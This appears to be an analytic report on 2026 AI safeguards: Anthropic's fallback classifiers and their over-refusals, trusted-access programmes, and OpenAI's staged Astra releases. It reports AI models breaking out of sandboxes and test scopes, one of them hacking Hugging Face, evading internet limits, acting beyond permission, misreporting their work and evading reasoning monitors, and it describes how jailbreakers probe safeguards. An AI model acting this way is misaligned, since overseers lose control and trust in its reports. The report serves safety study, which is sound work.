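Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted Anthropic's list of methods it could use: modifying the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of the model's parameters. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because the weakened answers still came from Fable, they wouldn't have counted towards the 5%.

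Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. The company could target a hidden one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

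The argument makes sense, because an attacker who sees a fallback notice knows immediately that the request has failed and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. To resist this, a visible classifier has to block many harmless requests close to the forbidden subject. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated system imitates such an attacker by rewinding or restarting the conversation whenever the safeguards block it, for up to 400 turns.

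Critics objected to the secrecy more than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", but in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected other reactions. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

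A hidden safeguard also makes a product hard to debug. Programmers who get a poor answer about training code normally suspect their prompt, their code or the model's limits. The safeguard would have added another possible cause that they couldn't check for. Suppose 5% of answers are poor for ordinary reasons and the safeguard weakens another 0.03%. The safeguard would cause only about one poor answer in 170, but users couldn't rule it out for any of them.

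Mowshowitz similarly thought that openly switching models in 0.3% of cases would do less damage than leaving people worried about hidden changes in 3% of their queries. He also pointed out that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways users can't see, which weakens the claim that Anthropic had broken a rule everyone else follows. However, users already know that models refuse some requests, but they reasonably expect a model that agrees to help with their code to do so as well as it can.

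Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. It apologised, said it had made the "wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API callers would receive a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, as it had predicted when it argued for hidden safeguards.

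Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing. By October, it was charging for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers stopped before the model had written anything. At Fable's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 probes of 5,000 tokens each would cost $50, which won't deter a well-funded attacker. Harmless users also have to pay when these classifiers flag their requests. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in these three categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point, so false alarms are presumably more common there.

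Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing the visible cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards for a single request in a few hours and took two days to extend the method to longer agent tasks.

### Ordinary work that fell back

Within days of the launch, users were posting examples of harmless requests that Fable didn't answer. The most extreme was "hello", from the headline of The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. If the report is accurate, the classifier may have reacted to something else in the model's context, such as a project file, but this is only a guess.

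Biology questions were an obvious problem because Anthropic had chosen to redirect most of them. Silicon Canals reported that a model marketed for scientific research couldn't explain what a prion is without switching to Opus. Addy Osmani, a programmer, saw Fable downgrade a request for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists a bug report in which a user asked Anthropic to allow laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research.

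Programmers had similar trouble with the cybersecurity classifier. Another bug report concerned a security architect's résumé. it-daily's *False Positives* described frequent problems in C, C++ and Rust, which are often used for software that works closely with hardware. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could reportedly cause a block or a fallback. Both are ordinary programming terms, and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword. If the reports are right, the classifier was reacting to particular words, as Llama 2 had on XSTest.

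People who study AI safety also ran into the filters. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, couldn't ask Fable about its own card, which discusses weapons and cyberattacks at length. He found that Opus 4.8 did the job well.

These complaints don't show how common the errors were, but Anthropic told The Register that it had made the safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives in biology. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

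Mowshowitz nevertheless defended the launch. He argued that without the fallback, users would have had Opus for everything, so a model that switches to Opus in 5% of sessions is still an improvement. This is a good argument for most users, since Opus 4.8 also remained available separately. It is much weaker for a virologist, who gained almost nothing from Fable, or for someone whose long coding task switched models halfway through.

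### Which model is being tested?

Fallback also made Fable hard to evaluate, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI report, explains. Evaluators could let Opus answer the flagged questions, which measures the product people use but mixes two models. Or they could count every refusal as a failure, which keeps Opus out of the score but penalizes Fable for questions it never got to answer. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published both kinds of score.

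| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The overall score hardly changed, but the science score fell by nearly 38 percentage points. On about 38% of all GPQA questions, Fable's safeguards refused and Opus then answered correctly. This is good evidence that fallback is better for users than refusal, at least for exam questions that a weaker model can answer. But Anthropic already sold a model that could easily answer many of the flagged questions, so blocking Fable from answering them probably prevented little harm.

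Results on long tasks were harder to interpret. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by agents, the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks and Opus took over partway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model did the work. App users see a notice, but automated software can easily miss the switch.

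Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. The difference doesn't measure the effect of switching models, because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation for another reason. Anthropic required all users of Fable and Mythos 5, including businesses, to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. This reduced some customers' confidentiality, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private test questions. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, including finding new attacks and reducing false positives, and would not train new Claude models on it.

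Anthropic can retune the classifiers without changing the model, so even a careful evaluation can soon go out of date. A useful result therefore needs a date and a fallback rate as well as a score.

Testing stopped altogether three days after launch, when Anthropic suspended access to both models. Anthropic apologised for the disruption in a notice on its launch page but did not give a cause there. It later posted a notice that the models were available again, and Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, reported their return on 2 July.

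### The August biology revision

On 6 August, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in its own apps and API, with other companies' cloud services to follow. Anthropic said the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

The team used much the same method as for the classifiers of 2025. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The team then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. ("Dual-use" means that the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.)

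Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks when people asked about symptoms, wanted help with laboratory results or were learning biology. Healthcare workers would get more help with clinical tasks. Fable still redirected dual-use requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable therefore remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and promised those users a route through trusted access. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quoted a user who joked that Fable still refused to explain human reproduction.

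The 85% reduction is good evidence that the product became less annoying, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Suppose Fable had 1,000 biology fallbacks a day before the update, and 20 of them were for dangerous requests. An 85% reduction would leave 150 fallbacks, whether the new classifier still caught all 20 dangerous requests or only ten.

As evidence that protection didn't fall, Anthropic says only that it checked the new classifier on harmful and dual-use content. The announcement gives no catch rate for either version and doesn't report any attempts to get around the new one.

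Protection may have held up. In 2025, a longer list of allowed subjects also made Anthropic's classifiers better at detecting attacks, so a classifier trained to recognise ordinary medicine may also get better at recognising what isn't. Fable also launched with Anthropic's narrower weapons classifiers, and the announcement doesn't mention any change to those.

But the revision also shrank the safety margin, the band of almost certainly harmless requests that Fable had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and some disguised requests would probably have fallen within that band. Running the old and new classifiers on the same plain and disguised harmful requests would show how much protection changed, especially if human testers then attacked the new version. Anthropic published comparisons of this kind for its January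 2026 classifiers. Without one for the August revision, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement for users weakened security.

### Fallback in later models

Anthropic later used fallback in other models. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1, again a more restricted version for the public, and Mythos 5.1 for selected users, according to the system card for the two models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the safeguards on Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5. The table shows what each model did with flagged requests, according to the October versions of Anthropic's help pages.

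| Model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to an Opus model | Falls back to an Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No fallback, similar safeguards to Opus 4.8 | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Blocked |

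Anthropic matched each model's safeguards to its abilities. Opus 5 was less capable than Fable at long biology research projects, so it didn't need Fable's broad biology classifier. Opus 5.5 was more capable, and users who upgraded to it faced a new restriction. In cybersecurity, both Opus models could still scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) could fall back.

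Fallback also depends on having a weaker model that is still good enough to be useful. As the table shows, all four newer models send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic has to keep that model running. As the newer models improve, the drop in quality after a cybersecurity false positive will grow unless the company finds a safe way to use a stronger fallback.

Anthropic also says that, for the Opus models, it considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives. The help page doesn't specify which signals or how much they count. This is sensible, because a malware question is less likely to be dangerous if it comes from an account with a long harmless record. But two people could ask the same question and get different models, and new customers would probably face more false alarms than established ones. An attacker could also steal a trusted account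 or slowly build one. The fallback notice shows users which model answered, but unless it also shows how their account affected the decision, they won't know whether rewording the question would help.

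## Limiting access by user and holding releases back (2026)

With trusted access, a company checks a user's identity or purpose and then lifts some restrictions for that user. OpenAI and Anthropic built such programmes for cybersecurity in 2026, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. A bank's security team and extortionists may each paste in a web server's code and ask for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

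### The same request from different people

A classifier that reads only the request can't tell these two apart. The odds that the request comes from an attacker are

odds for this group of users × (share of attackers' requests that look like this / share of defenders' requests that look like this)

If the two shares are equal, the second factor is 1, and a better classifier won't help. The company can still change the first factor by checking who its users are.

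Suppose helping one attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as helping one defender does good (an invented figure). The company should then help only if the odds that a request comes from an attacker are below 1 to 1,000. If one in 100 requests from the public comes from an attacker, the odds are 1 to 99, and the company should refuse them all, even though 99 of the 100 come from defenders. If checks on users reduce the attackers' share to one in 10,000, it should help the users who pass. If the company applied one rule for what to refuse to both groups, it would either refuse checked users it should help or help with public requests it should refuse.

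### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to give more evidence that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. An early benefit was access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code.

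OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that the company may ask applicants about their organisation, their cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work they want to do, and that approval isn't automatic. Individuals also go through a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks like those at a bank. Since 1 September, they have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who don't can keep using ChatGPT but lose the extra access.

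The programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. The higher tier came with a more advanced model, Moon reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026). By December, approved customers of Amazon's cloud service could use GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna through the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, to look for flaws in their own applications. Through Daybreak Red, they could use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model OpenAI introduced in November, according to *OpenAI анонсировала GPT-6.2 Cyber и выделяет $25 млн на киберзащиту* (2026).

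In the Codex app, approved users get fewer refusals only on the requests for which they turn this option on. OpenAI still monitors that work and restricts the most dangerous kinds of help. Users outside the programme get the standard safeguards, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get stricter ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first restricted a whole model instead of some of its functions. On 7 April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners in its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic started with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

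| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Organisations and individuals who apply | Organisations Anthropic invites |
| What they get | Fewer refusals and, in the higher tier, a specialised model | A model that isn't on general sale |
| Misuse controls | Monitoring, with the riskiest help still restricted | Probes that monitor but don't block |
| Everyone else | Standard safeguards, stricter for risky accounts | No access to Mythos Preview; since June, Claude Fable with fallback |

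Some observers suspected that Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview as marketing. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit thread in which people recalled GPT-2, an earlier model that OpenAI had withheld over safety concerns. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, took the danger seriously because Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A company can benefit from the attention and still be right that software makers need time to fix the flaws.

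How much time defenders get depends on how fast other models catch up. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model in September, ran its own code on the target in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work released in November, did so in 50.5%. Restricting only the most capable model therefore gives defenders a short head start, perhaps a matter of months.

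### Who gets left out

All 11 of Glasswing's launch partners are American. A small security firm in Nairobi had no obvious way to join at launch, though this doesn't mean Anthropic rejected foreign applicants. OpenAI's programme is easier to enter because individuals can apply. But OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which probably favours large organisations. Early members included Bank of America, BlackRock and Citi, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Approval rates by country and team size would show how uneven access is.

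In December, OpenAI offered up to $25 million in cloud credits to organisations in sectors connected with essential services, capped at $50,000 each. The credits could help at least 500 organisations with the cost, but they don't help an unaffiliated researcher who can't pass the identity checks.

Those checks also create a privacy problem. Some security researchers publish under pseudonyms because companies or governments have threatened them, and they would have to trust OpenAI and its identity checker with their real names. VPN Central reports that OpenAI may limit customers whose data it doesn't retain, because it can't see how they use the model. A hospital that wants strict confidentiality might therefore have to accept a less helpful model.

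Stolen accounts are a more direct danger, because the thief gets the access that the owner was trusted with. If 10,000 people had access and criminals took over one account in 1,000 each year, they would gain ten accounts a year with a model that refuses less. Passkeys stop most theft through fake login pages, because the secret never leaves the device. They don't help if the thief already controls the owner's computer or works for the trusted organisation. A stolen Mythos Preview account would be worse in one respect, because Anthropic's probes would report the misuse without blocking it. Anthropic compensates by giving access to far fewer partners, so it has fewer to monitor.

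### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

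On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

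The company also extended its monitoring with probes that read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the compute it monitored. Anthropic's January cascade for weapons questions added about 1%, but its task was much narrower than that of a monitor for agents, which has to detect a theft made up of many ordinary-looking steps.

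On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model. In one test, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and run commands on the computer behind it. It had also used two previously unknown flaws during a test meant to involve only known ones.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with selected organisations, according to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). The general version could review code for security problems but refused to write exploits. OpenAI first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to Daybreak Blue. It warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the API the task stops,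 which is a serious problem for a business running an agent overnight.

OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers add another layer of protection, but this estimate shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone.

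It also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning to stay within its instructions everywhere.

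By November, OpenAI had narrowed access to the advanced functions. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, only users with separate approval for Daybreak Red could get the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter defaults limited some legitimate research and made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

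PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objected that OpenAI had put comparable capabilities on sale to the public two weeks after restricting them to vetted teams. The objection overlooks the public version's stricter refusals, but it is a fair warning, because anyone who gets past those refusals gains much the same ability.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Between these two releases, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

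In tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor. It also gave up less often when a task became hard, an improvement users would have liked.

These results may be connected. An agent needs persistence to finish much work, but one that never gives up may also look for ways around restrictions. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities, and the episode resembles the alignment tax on InstructGPT in reverse, since OpenAI had gained persistence but lost some control over how the model used it.

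OpenAI named specific faults in this model and held it back, whereas in April 2025 it launched GPT-4o despite vague concerns from staff. This is evidence that its pre-launch checks had become stronger, although OpenAI hasn't said what rate of each fault it would have accepted.

OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1's underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than the shelved model, but outsiders can't check this without results for both, and there is no public threshold to judge them against.

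### Safeguards that didn't cover every route

People use a model before its public launch. OpenAI added a monitor that looks at sequences of actions before it restored limited staff access to the long-running model it described in July 2026, because each step can look harmless on its own. For Astra, OpenAI went further and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

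Safeguards are often weaker in internal use than in the product. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The company had monitored its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

Anthropic had a similar gap for much longer. Its August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million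 exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each.

The contractors were a lower risk than the public because outside vendors had vetted them. But the 11-month gap undermines Anthropic's argument that it could tolerate occasional public jailbreaks because a weapons project takes a long time. A contractor with such a project would not have needed to jailbreak the classifiers during those months.

Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of the gap, though to no higher than "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for disclosing alarming information that it could have kept to itself. The disclosure is useful to other developers because the fault was unrelated to the classifiers' quality. Even if they had caught every harmful request in testing, they could still have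 missed all of those from the contractors.

A developer can look for this fault by calculating

coverage = exchanges the safeguard scored / exchanges the model served

separately for each route, including the chat app, the API, other companies' clouds, staff tools, training runs and contractor platforms. An average across all routes could hide the problem. If contractors had produced 1% of all exchanges, overall coverage would have been 99%, but an attacker on the contractor platform would have faced no classifier. A second check is to send a harmless test phrase that the safeguard is built to block through every route each day. If an answer comes back, something is disconnected.

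Monitoring only helps if someone acts on the alerts. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause a run if they couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had that priority, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

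### Learning from use or proving safety first

Supporters of gradual release can point to faults that appeared only when people used a model. Employees found new failures in OpenAI's long-running agent, and complaints about Claude Fable 5 helped show that its biology classifier was too strict. Real misuse can also differ from what developers expect. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and argues that AI is more dangerous for making every stage of an attack faster and easier than for writing exploits. A company that tested only exploit writing would have missed much of this danger.

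Delaying a release also harms people. A hospital whose software has an undiscovered flaw is worse off if its defenders get a capable model six months later, especially if attackers get one elsewhere first.

One argument for requiring proof of safety before release is that a rollback can't undo some harms. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within days, but nobody can recall an exploit or a recipe for a pathogen once an attacker has it. Developers also learn little about rare disasters from a gradual release until one happens. And a company that has already announced a model has a financial reason to read ambiguous results favourably. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, though the timing doesn't prove that competition affected the decision.

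In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. With a safety case, the developer has to show that the system is safe enough, whereas in an ordinary launch review somebody often has to find a reason to stop the launch.

For a model like Astra, the main claim might be that attackers can't use it to break into well-protected systems. That claim would depend on several others: that safeguards cover every route, that jailbreaks rarely give useful help, that trusted accounts stay under their owners' control, and that monitors stop the model if it acts on its own. A reviewer could test each claim. The contractor gap would have disproved the claim that safeguards cover every route for Anthropic's classifiers, even if the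 evidence for the other claims had been excellent.

It is hard to decide what evidence is enough. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also be realistic enough that the model behaves normally. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some experiments. A safety case that relies mainly on good behaviour in tests therefore becomes less convincing as models improve.

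Physical and technical limits are easier to verify. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, and an engineer can check that a model is offline without knowing the model's goals. But many products would be useless without internet access, since customers buy agents partly to work online.

The events of 2026 favour treating safeguards that are too strict differently from those that are too weak. If a safeguard is too strict, users notice, complain and can switch to another model, so a company can reasonably start strict and loosen it later. If a safeguard lets an attacker build a working exploit, the company may not find out until the attack. OpenAI's September release of Astra roughly followed this division, giving customers the general model but limiting exploit writing to a few testers. GPT-6.1 Astra also supports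 requiring proof before release, because OpenAI found its faults in internal tests before any customer did.
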